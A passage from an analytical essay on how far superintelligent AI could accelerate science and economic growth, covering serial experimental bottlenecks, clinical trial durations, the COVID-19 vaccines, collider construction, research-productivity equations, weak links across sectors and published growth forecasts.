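times faster. Suppose a project takes ten years, with eight years of thinking and two of growing cells, so p is 0.8. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the eight years shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 2.8 years, which is about 3.6 times faster. If thinking becomes instant, the cells still need two years, so the gain is only fivefold. The table shows how many times faster the whole project becomes.

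| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |

Some of the remaining time is spent on manual work, which machines might eventually speed up. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) gives the example of research with two steps, summarising papers and moving fluids between test tubes. If AI does only the summarising, people still have to move the fluids before anyone can write the next paper. Robots already do some laboratory work, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs a biotechnology company, says in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) that they still struggle with biology because it involves many small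 decisions based on faint signals. A superintelligence might design better robots, but an experiment that needs adult mice would still have to wait for them to grow up.

### Fewer steps and more projects

Amdahl's formula applies to a fixed set of steps, but a better plan could remove some of them. Suppose the two years of growing cells consist of four six-month experiments, each designed after the biologist sees the last result. If a superintelligence chose experiments so well that two were enough, the project would take one year instead of ten. If it could also run those two at the same time, the project would take six months, a twentyfold gain. An experiment that depends on an earlier result is a serial step, and running more experiments in parallel does not shorten it.

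The formula also describes only one project. If 100 teams each take two years, they produce 100 results in that time. A field can therefore make discoveries much faster by running more projects at once, without shortening any of them, as long as they don't depend on one another.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guesses that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that most of these discoveries could happen in parallel. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five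 to ten years.

His estimate depends on how long the chains of serial steps are, which nobody knows. If the next century of biology includes a chain of 20 discoveries that each need the one before, and each takes three months of experiments, the chain will take five years. If each takes a year, it will take 20 years, however many AI biologists there are.

Amodei's main example of an avoidable delay is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He writes that scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. But researchers spent some of those years on steps that had to be done in order. They noticed the repeated DNA in 1987. In 2005 they linked it to immunity by matching it to the DNA of viruses, much of which nobody had sequenced in the 1980s, and in 2007 they confirmed the link by experiment. A superintelligence would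 probably have saved some of the 25 years, but not all.

### Better drugs and faster trials

Amodei also suggests that a drug that works really well could take about a year from start to finish. In a June 2026 essay, he writes that drugs usually take seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process.

Ruxandra Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. She attributes the one-year figure to an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In the published transcript, Patel supposes that trials take a year, while Amodei says they will go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". Her argument still applies to Amodei's essay. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials that take eight years, and ten of them work, which is about the current rate. If better design raised that to 50, patients would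 get five times as many new drugs, but the first would still take eight years.

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as these women do and respond to the same drugs. In Phase III, the large final trials before approval, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 57.8% of all drugs. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

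The trials are so large because the researchers have to wait for people to break bones, and few do in any one year. Let h be the fracture rate with the new drug divided by the rate with the existing treatment. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual statistical test and two groups of equal size, a trial needs about

42 / (ln h)²

fractures. A drug that prevents a fifth of fractures (h = 0.8) needs about 840. If 12,000 people take part and 2% of them break a bone each year, that takes three and a half years. A drug that prevents half of all fractures needs only about 87, which the same trial would record in less than five months.

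This supports Amodei's reply that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. But the drug would also need time to strengthen bones, and halving the fracture rate is much harder when the comparison group already receives a good treatment. Small trials are also less likely to detect rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one user in 5,000, there is about a 70% chance of at least one case in a trial that gives the drug to 6,000 people, but only an 11% chance in a trial that gives it to 600.

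Slow trials can also stop companies from starting work on a drug. Teslo cites a 2015 study by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours. Regulators accept early signs of benefit in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, so blood-cancer trials are shorter and companies can sell the drugs for longer before their patents run out. The two kinds of cancer differ in other ways, so trial length may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of the gap, better AI could increase the number of cancer drugs while doing less for diseases that need longer trials.

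### Which delays could change

Clinical trials are delayed by biological waiting, recruitment and rules. Nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown, but the proportions matter. Suppose a trial takes eight years, with three spent waiting for the disease to develop, three on recruitment and two on paperwork. If reorganisation halved the time spent on recruitment and paperwork, the trial would still take five and a half years. To go much faster, researchers would have to find an outcome they could measure sooner.

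Doctors call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. For example, a trial could measure bone density instead of counting fractures. Density can be measured in every participant, but only a few will break a bone, so the trial could be much smaller and shorter. According to Teslo, the effort to get regulators to accept this measure took 12 years. The main obstacles were organisational rather than scientific. Different companies held the trial data, nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that all their rivals could use, and the approval process was slow and unclear. A superintelligence could have analysed the combined data very quickly, but someone would still have had to persuade the companies to share it.

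Regulators also have good reason to be careful about surrogates. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride raised bone density in women's spines by about a third, but it did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women broke other bones more often. To show that a surrogate predicts what patients care about, researchers need trials that measure both. As Transformer points out, AI could help validate measures that would make trials faster, but the data to train it would have to come from trials run at the current pace.

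Recruitment is easier to reorganise. A trial of 12,000 people takes two and a half years to fill if 200 hospitals each enrol two patients a month, and half as long with 400 hospitals. Teslo grants that AI can already help choose hospitals and find suitable patients. Amodei suggests comparing treated patients with data from people outside the trial, which could halve the number of volunteers if it removed the need for an untreated group. But the people outside the trial may have been sicker or received worse care, which would make the new drug look better than it is.

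Governments could change some rules almost at once. In the United States, a company usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a drug on people, and an ethics board also reviews the trial. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the drug regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. Teslo reports that Australian sites start giving people the drug about twice as fast, but her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. Adopting Australia's rules would take only a little off an eight-year process. The larger benefit might be that researchers find out sooner how a drug affects people, since animal results often don't carry over.

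Amodei wants regulators to decide now what would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some tests, such as toxicity studies in several animal species. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, also recommends that the FDA move faster. It recommends checking whether a model is credible for the particular decision it supports, but stresses that a prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients. Drug companies' computers have improved for decades, yet according to OpenAI, the cost of developing a drug roughly doubles every nine years. This suggests that computing power was not the main constraint on companies, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail.

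### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines show how much faster development can be when governments, companies and regulators reorganise it. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s. The American company Moderna went from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in 342 days.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
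|---|---|---|
| Design from the published genetic sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
| First batch, laboratory tests and permission for a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, up to the start of Phase III | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase III, up to the first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Further follow-up and American authorisation | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

Designing the vaccine took less than 1% of the total time, so a superintelligence that did it instantly would have saved only two days. Scientists also had to think at later stages, when they planned the trials and studied the results.

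The vaccine could be designed quickly because much of the thinking had already been done. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule in the vaccine that carries instructions to cells, so that it provoked less inflammation. Research on earlier coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and how to hold it in a useful shape. The 342 days came after at least 15 years of earlier work, and a vaccine for a new disease without that background would have taken much longer.

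Public money let companies overlap steps that they would normally take one after another. The American government gave Moderna almost $1 billion to develop its vaccine, and in August 2020 it ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Moderna could therefore expand production during the trials.

When steps overlap like this, a drug's chance of success can affect its timetable. Suppose a $200 million factory is worthless if the drug fails. At the average Phase III success rate of 57.8%, building it early makes financial sense only if the time saved would be worth at least $146 million when the drug succeeds. If AI raised the success rate to 90%, that threshold would fall to about $22 million. Companies with better predictions could therefore decide to run more steps in parallel, even without public money, but people would still have to wait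 for the trial.

High infection rates shortened Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial. The company enrolled about 30,000 people, and its first result came from 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the company would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. An American Zika vaccine trial that began in 2017 could not show whether the vaccine prevented disease, because too few people were catching the virus by then.

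Some steps still took a fixed amount of time. Participants received two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose. Even with instant recruitment, those requirements alone would have taken about three months. Amodei argues that regulators should have approved the vaccines in about two months instead of nine. To do that, they would have had to accept less follow-up or decide before a full trial had shown how well the vaccines worked.

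Vaccines still had to be distributed after they were authorised. Amodei told Patel that distribution took a year and a half, but by mid-2022 fewer than a quarter of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

### Building a particle collider

In physics, the slowest step is often building the instrument. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the origin of mass, in 1964, but physicists did not find it until 2012. The European laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider, the machine they used, in 1994 and first sent protons around it in September 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault damaged many of its magnets, and repairs took more than a year.

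Amodei thinks particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by building a bigger collider sooner. CERN's proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider needs a circular tunnel about 91 km long and would not start operating until the 2040s.

Much of that delay comes from funding and politics rather than physics. If a boring machine digs 15 metres a day, one machine would need almost 17 years to dig the tunnel, while eight would need about two. But CERN has to pay for a collider largely out of a fairly steady annual budget, and its member states have to agree to build it. If governments provided the money sooner, workers could dig more of the tunnel at once and several factories could make magnets at the same time. Engineers would still have to install, cool and test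 the machine before using it, and a fault like the one in 2008 might appear only when they switched it on.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how quickly a government can build if it hardly worries about cost. The government built several kinds of uranium plant at once, without waiting to see which worked best, and finished the first large plutonium reactor in about a year. It also left radioactive waste that Americans are still paying to clean up. The management scholar Gautam Mukunda, in a News India Times column, cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that the Los Alamos laboratory, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost. Plants to produce uranium and plutonium took 80%. These are shares of cost, not time, and designing the plants also took much thought.

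### Which fields could speed up most

Mukunda argues that AI makes the most progress where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting. The table compares illustrative waiting times. The last column shows how many serial steps would fit into ten years if thinking between them took no time.

| Type of research | Wait for one result | Serial steps in ten years |
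|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked mathematics | 1 hour | About 88,000 |
| Chemistry with quick reactions | 1 day | About 3,650 |
| Experiments on cells | 2 weeks | About 260 |
| Experiments on mice | 6 months | 20 |
| Trials that count fractures | 4 years | 2 or 3 |
| Physics that needs a new collider | 20 years | None or 1 |

A field would speed up most if its researchers now spend far more time preparing experiments than waiting for results. A chemist who takes a month to plan and set up a one-day reaction could in principle work about 30 times faster, if robots did the setup. If a drug company takes four years to find a candidate and eight years to test it, finding the candidate instantly would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster.

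Mathematics and software could therefore speed up most. Machine learning should also move fast, although its largest experiments need data centres, which Amodei says take a year or two to build. Chemistry, materials science and protein design would come next, because a robotic laboratory can run many short tests at once. Vaccines for common infections could also arrive much sooner if governments paid for parallel work, as they did in 2020.

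Mukunda expects the benefits of intelligence to shrink as AI solves the problems with fast feedback and leaves the slow ones. Amodei expects AI to find ways round some of the slow steps, for example by developing cell experiments that predict more accurately what a drug will do in people. Both could be right, since better tools might replace a six-month mouse experiment with a two-week cell experiment without making collider experiments any faster.

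Research on ageing would probably be among the slowest to speed up. Kimmel, whose company works on longevity, says researchers can't measure primate lifespans on a large scale. Amodei thinks AI could help double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but concedes that people might not know by then that it had succeeded.

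## From faster science to faster growth

If a superintelligence made research several times more productive, total factor productivity (TFP) would grow faster for a few decades and then return to roughly its old growth rate. That result comes from an equation that many economists use to connect research with productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu use it in this form:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−φ) × I^λ.

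A is TFP, and I is research input, the people and equipment an economy puts into research. The constant c sets how much growth a given amount of research produces. If reorganisation yields m times as many discoveries from the same inputs, it multiplies c by m.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much discovery speeds up as research input grows. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the rate by only 41%, usually because researchers duplicate each other's work. In the earlier example, 100 laboratories that picked at random from 100 experiments covered 63 of them. With 200 laboratories they would cover 87, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45.

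The exponent φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as TFP rises. If φ is 0, they don't get harder. If φ is 3.1 and λ is 1, an economy that has doubled its TFP needs almost nine times as much research input to keep growing at the same rate.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Its 2017 draft reports a similar pattern for the whole American economy. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has fallen somewhat, so growth per unit of effort has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

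Many earlier growth models assumed that φ was 0, in which case a tenfold m would permanently raise growth tenfold. But with λ at 1, the same assumption implies that American growth should have risen 23-fold since the 1930s.

When research input grows steadily, TFP growth settles at λ/φ times the growth rate of research input. Erdil and Besiroglu take a λ/φ of about 0.32 from the published paper, while the 2017 draft implies 0.29. In the draft, research effort grew by 4.3% a year, which would support TFP growth of about 1.4% a year if λ/φ is 0.32.

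### A tenfold research multiplier

To find the effect of m, let x be TFP with reorganisation divided by TFP without it, and let g be the growth rate without it. Research inputs stay on their old path, so they cancel out, and

growth with reorganisation = g × m × x^(−φ).

At first x is 1, so growth jumps m-fold. As x rises, further ideas get harder to find and growth slows. It is back at g when m × x^(−φ) equals 1, which happens when x = m^(1/φ). After t years,

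x = [m − (m − 1) × e^(−φgt)]^(1/φ).

With m = 10, λ = 1, φ = 3.1 and starting growth of 1% a year, TFP growth averages about 5% a year over the first decade.

| Years after reorganisation | TFP growth | TFP relative to the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 4.3% | 1.31 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.48 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1.69 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.95 |
| Long run | 1.0% | 2.09 |

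Science stays ten times as productive as it would have been at the same level of technology, but researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. About half of the eventual gain, measured in logarithms, arrives in the first nine years. The evidence on research organisation supports an m between 1.1 and 2.5, far below 10. With the middle estimate of 1.35, TFP would end up only about 10% higher.

The effect would vary widely between fields. In the 2017 draft, the figure equivalent to φ is only 0.2 for computer chips, but 4.5 or 7.2 for corn, depending on how one counts corn research. If these figures stayed constant, raising m tenfold would eventually increase corn yields by 38–67% and chip density 100,000-fold. Physical limits would probably stop chips from improving that much, so the equation is more reliable for modest changes than for extreme ones.

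As with institutional reform, higher TFP would also attract investment. When capital earns about a third of income, this investment adds roughly half again to the long-run growth from TFP alone, according to a formula in Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). If TFP became 2.1 times as high, output would eventually become about three times as high. But firms need years to build the extra factories and equipment, so the gain from investment would be smaller in the first decade.

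### Bad organisation may look like harder ideas

Research productivity may be falling for reasons other than ideas running out. The forum post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares the economy with a car that burns more fuel without accelerating, perhaps because of diminishing returns, or perhaps because the driver left the handbrake on. Bloom and his co-authors mention in their draft that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. Scientists might also be spending more time on paperwork.

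If worsening organisation caused half of the fall in research productivity, the true φ would be about 1.6 instead of 3.1, and a tenfold m would eventually raise TFP 4.4-fold. Under the same assumption, stopping the decline in organisation would also double long-run TFP growth, from 1% to 2% a year, as long as research input kept growing. The one-half share is only an assumption, but it shows that using the measured φ of 3.1 could underestimate the gains a superintelligence might achieve through reorganisation.

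### Duplication and λ

The data give a better estimate of λ/φ than of either exponent alone. A lower λ therefore implies a lower φ, and the same m then has a larger effect. The table again uses m = 10, starting growth of 1% and λ/φ = 0.32.

| λ | φ | Average TFP growth in the first decade | Final TFP relative to the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 5.5% | 2.7 |
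| 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.3% | 4.4 |

Hiring ten times as many researchers would instead eventually raise TFP 2.1-fold in every row, because a low λ means the extra researchers would duplicate each other's work. If duplication is common, a reform that makes discoveries ten times as frequent is worth much more than a tenfold increase in staff.

Reorganisation might also reduce duplication and so raise λ. Duplication gets worse as research expands, so preventing it would become more valuable every year. In the last row of the table, research input grows by 3.1% a year and TFP by 1%. If better coordination raised λ from 0.5 to 0.75 and left φ unchanged, long-run TFP growth would rise to 1.5%. This would be a growth effect rather than a level effect, but it would be slow. If the number of discoveries were initially unchanged, growth would reach only 1.2% after 30 years. The faster growth would also last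 only while research input kept growing, which is harder to sustain when the population isn't growing.

### When growth could keep accelerating

All these calculations keep research inputs on their old path. An economy with three times the output could spend three times as much on research, but scientists' wages tend to rise with output, so the larger budget would hire roughly the same number of people.

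AI researchers could change this, because an economy can build more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu describe output as A × K^β, where K is everything that investment can increase and β measures how strongly output responds to it. Growth keeps accelerating if

λ/φ + β > 1.

With λ/φ at 0.32, growth accelerates only if β is above 0.68. If β equals capital's share of income, about a third today, the sum of λ/φ and β is 0.65 and growth does not accelerate. If AI could do people's jobs, K would include the workforce, so β could approach 1 and the sum could approach 1.32.

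The research multiplier, m, does not appear in this condition, so multiplying discoveries by ten still gives a boost that fades if β is too low. With a high enough β, growth would accelerate even without better organisation, though a higher m would make it happen sooner. Less duplication could help meet the condition, because raising λ from 0.5 to 0.75 with the same φ would lower the necessary β from 0.68 to 0.52. But meeting it would still depend mostly on automation. Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production reliably raises growth, while automating research alone may or may not do so.

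Estimates of how much automation this would take depend heavily on the model. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI has automated 13% of tasks in every sector, including research. Automating 8% would be enough to double long-run growth. But their calculation assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. They expect that in practice the tasks left to people would hold output back, although automating new tasks fast enough could offset this. Even above the threshold, growth might take decades to become very fast.

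AI research is a narrower version of the same loop, since better AI can help researchers build better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate roughly 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, so the loop seems too weak to sustain itself at present, though it has been getting stronger. They also warn that AI might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at valuable work elsewhere in the economy.

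### Weak links across the economy

A weak link is an essential step that holds back the whole process, however fast the other steps become. Amdahl's law describes this limit within one project, and a similar limit affects whole economies. If car factories become a thousand times better at making engines but no better at making tyres, they can't sell many more cars.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. When a sector becomes much more productive, its output gets cheaper, so its share of spending tends to fall and sectors that improve more slowly make up more of the economy. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, so even very rapid progress in farming would add little to total growth today. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated both production and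 research, but that a few hard-to-automate tasks could prevent it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple formula for the most that automating some tasks could achieve. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and become infinitely productive, output rises to

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

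Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% if σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. If half of all human work became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by just under a fifth with σ = 0.3, but would more than triple with σ = 0.75. If AI automated all but 5% of tasks and σ were 0.3, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks.

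Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

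These results are preliminary and depend on some uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they call this a "heroic measurement". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to different views of weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth would accelerate only after AI had automated the vast majority of weak links. He writes that computers can already invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which one to invert.

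Weak links would reduce the gain from faster science if the discoveries were concentrated in a few sectors. Consider an economy with two equal halves and a σ of 0.5. If research doubled productivity in one half, and no workers moved between them, output would rise by 33%. If it instead raised productivity by 41% in both halves, the same total improvement in logarithms, output would rise by 41%. A superintelligence could therefore raise growth by directing research towards neglected sectors such as construction, even if it made no more discoveries in total.

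However, subtracting a large penalty for weak links from the earlier estimates would partly count them twice. The estimate of λ/φ comes from TFP in the whole economy, so it already reflects the uneven progress of the past. Weak links would reduce the gain further only if a superintelligence made progress more uneven than before. That is quite likely at first, because mathematics and software can speed up much more than medicine or construction.

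### From written code to finished software

Software development gives some of the best evidence of how many more products get finished when work speeds up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had been equally active a year earlier.

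AI coding tools became much more powerful between 2022 and 2026. Early ones suggested code as a developer typed, later ones worked alongside the developer, and the newest could complete a task alone. The first kind raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to a program) by 40%. Adding the second brought the total increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. But the effect was smaller at each later step towards a finished product.

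| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Releases rose by only 30% because people still had to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when the software was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ between the AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The benefit may be even smaller than the rise in releases suggests. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps might have been worse, or people might have needed more time to find them.

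The study was not randomised, so developers may have adopted AI when they were about to become busier anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at activity before adoption and running the same test on coding tools without AI. Their data leave out much of the software that companies write for their own use, and faster coding could be valuable there even without a public release.

Randomised evidence on how much AI speeds up work is getting harder to collect. The research organisation METR (2026) reports that AI slowed experienced developers by 20% in an experiment it ran from February to June 2025. It started a larger experiment that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks the new results probably underestimate how much AI speeds developers up, since those who refused may be the ones it helps most.

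Estimates of m from these figures vary widely depending on what is counted. If discoveries rose as much as commits did, m would be 2.8 and TFP would eventually be 39% higher. If they rose only as much as releases did, m would be 1.3 and TFP would eventually be 9% higher. A software release is a poor proxy for a scientific discovery, but research has similar later steps, such as checking a result and turning it into something people can use.

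### Waiting for firms to use discoveries

A discovery raises TFP only when people use it. American factories got less than 5% of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1900, about two decades after the first public power stations opened. That share did not reach half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that much of the benefit came even later, once owners had redesigned their factories. Owners of steam-powered factories had placed machines around a central shaft, but small electric motors let them arrange the machines in the order of the work.

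Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. AI coding tools have spread very quickly, but *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found that adoption differed between countries and that only experienced developers became more productive.

Slow adoption can remove much of the early gain without changing the final level of TFP. If each year firms adopted a tenth of the discoveries they weren't yet using, TFP growth with m = 10 would average 2.7% over the first decade instead of 4.9%. TFP would still end up 2.1 times as high, because firms would adopt the remaining discoveries later.

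A superintelligence could shorten the delay by showing each firm which discoveries would suit it and training the staff to use them. This would be a level effect. If firms used discoveries ten years late on average while TFP grew by 1% a year, removing the delay would raise TFP once, by about 10%. Part of that gain would overlap with the gain from better management. Some of the delay would remain, because a firm with a nearly new furnace often has good reason to wear it out before buying a better one.

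## How large the combined effect could be

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth run from an extra 0.1 percentage points a year to total growth above 30%. Most forecasters start from the amount of work AI could do. Amodei, unusually, puts a number on better economic decisions, but he offers it as a hope for poor countries rather than a prediction. An estimate for reorganisation alone must therefore start from the reform multiplier, M, and the research multiplier, m.

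### What forecasters assume

Daron Acemoglu published one of the lowest forecasts in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 5%, by the average saving on each, about 15%. This gave a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the decade. American GDP would rise by 0.93% to 1.56%, depending on how much firms invest, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. Their middle estimate was that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

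The formula does not include better institutions. Acemoglu is best known for his research on institutions, but *From Firms to Computation* (2025) notes that his recent work treats AI mainly as a factor of production.

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, includes a forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. It separates AI's effect on the level of output from its effect on growth. They supposed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive over ten years. These workers earn about 60% of all wages, so output would rise by 18%. Faster innovation would then permanently add about one percentage point to annual growth. Over 20 years, the two effects together would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, again without any reform.

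The three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues differ mainly in how much work AI does by 2030. If it performs 4%, 12% or 30% of the economy's tasks, American growth reaches 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, respectively. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the extreme scenario would probably need AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Some economists who read a draft saw that scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. At a meeting in Bangkok in October 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark quoted the extreme scenario's projection of $44 trillion for American GDP in 2030. He admitted it sounded far-fetched and said it would require new industries and inventions, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*.

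Moll and Imas think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years than double digits, though they do not call it a forecast. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
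- Firms invest, and somebody can afford to buy the output.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

If each of the five had an independent 80% chance of happening, all five would happen only about a third of the time. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. A superintelligence that improved institutions could make some of the five more likely, for example by changing rules that slow automation or limit the land available for building.

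*From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 column in the Korea Times, is more sceptical. It argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that output would rise by only 20% because these sectors make up only about 20% of the American and British economies. Yet a 20% rise over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, almost doubling the American rate. The column also assumes that AI will do little for construction and care. Automation may well be slow in those sectors, but planning reform could raise construction output without automation.

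Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones also expects a modest effect for a decade or two, even if AI keeps improving rapidly. Coey quotes figures from Jones's work with Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040.

### Amodei's hope for poor countries

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20% a year. Ten percentage points would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and ten from the spread of new technologies, including medical ones. He cites East Asia as a precedent, where officials chose a few important policies, such as promoting exports, and economies grew by about 10% a year. He thinks AI finance ministers and central bankers might match or exceed that rate.

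Growth of 10% a year multiplies output by 2.6 in ten years and by 6.7 in twenty. If countries would have grown by 4% anyway, better decisions would need to produce an M of about 1.75 after ten years and 3.1 after twenty. The evidence on India supports an M of roughly 1.3 to 3. Amodei's figure is therefore possible for a decade, but only if governments completed a reform in ten years that economists would expect to take far longer. To sustain that growth for 20 years, India would need to gain about as much as the highest estimate of what it could get by copying better-organised countries.

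The historical precedent is also weaker than it looks, because none of the long booms that Pritchett and Summers list averaged 10% annual growth in output per person. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, one participant cites double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Both can be true, since total output grows faster than output per person when the population is rising, and a boom with a lower average can include a few years of double-digit growth.

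Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about new technology, because people's choices constrain an economy more. He doubts that AI could replace markets with a central plan, and doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to AI.

In February 2026 he suggested in the *New York Times* that AI could raise growth to roughly 10–15% a year. That figure does not separate reorganisation from automation and research. It is close to Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which none of the extra growth comes from reform.

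### Forecasts of much faster technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in their Forethought paper that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If TFP would otherwise grow by 1% a year, a century of progress would multiply it by 2.7. To do that in ten years, TFP would have to grow by about 10% a year. Under the research equation with λ = 1 and φ = 3.1, research effort at the end of the decade would have to be about 220 times today's level, because ideas would be getting harder to find so quickly. Even if m were 2.5, AI would have to supply about a ninetyfold increase in effort.

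MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of the increase to come from the quantity of AI research. They estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect institutions to fall behind, and compare this to living through the century from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Good advice from AI might help, but legislatures and courts would still have to follow their usual schedules.

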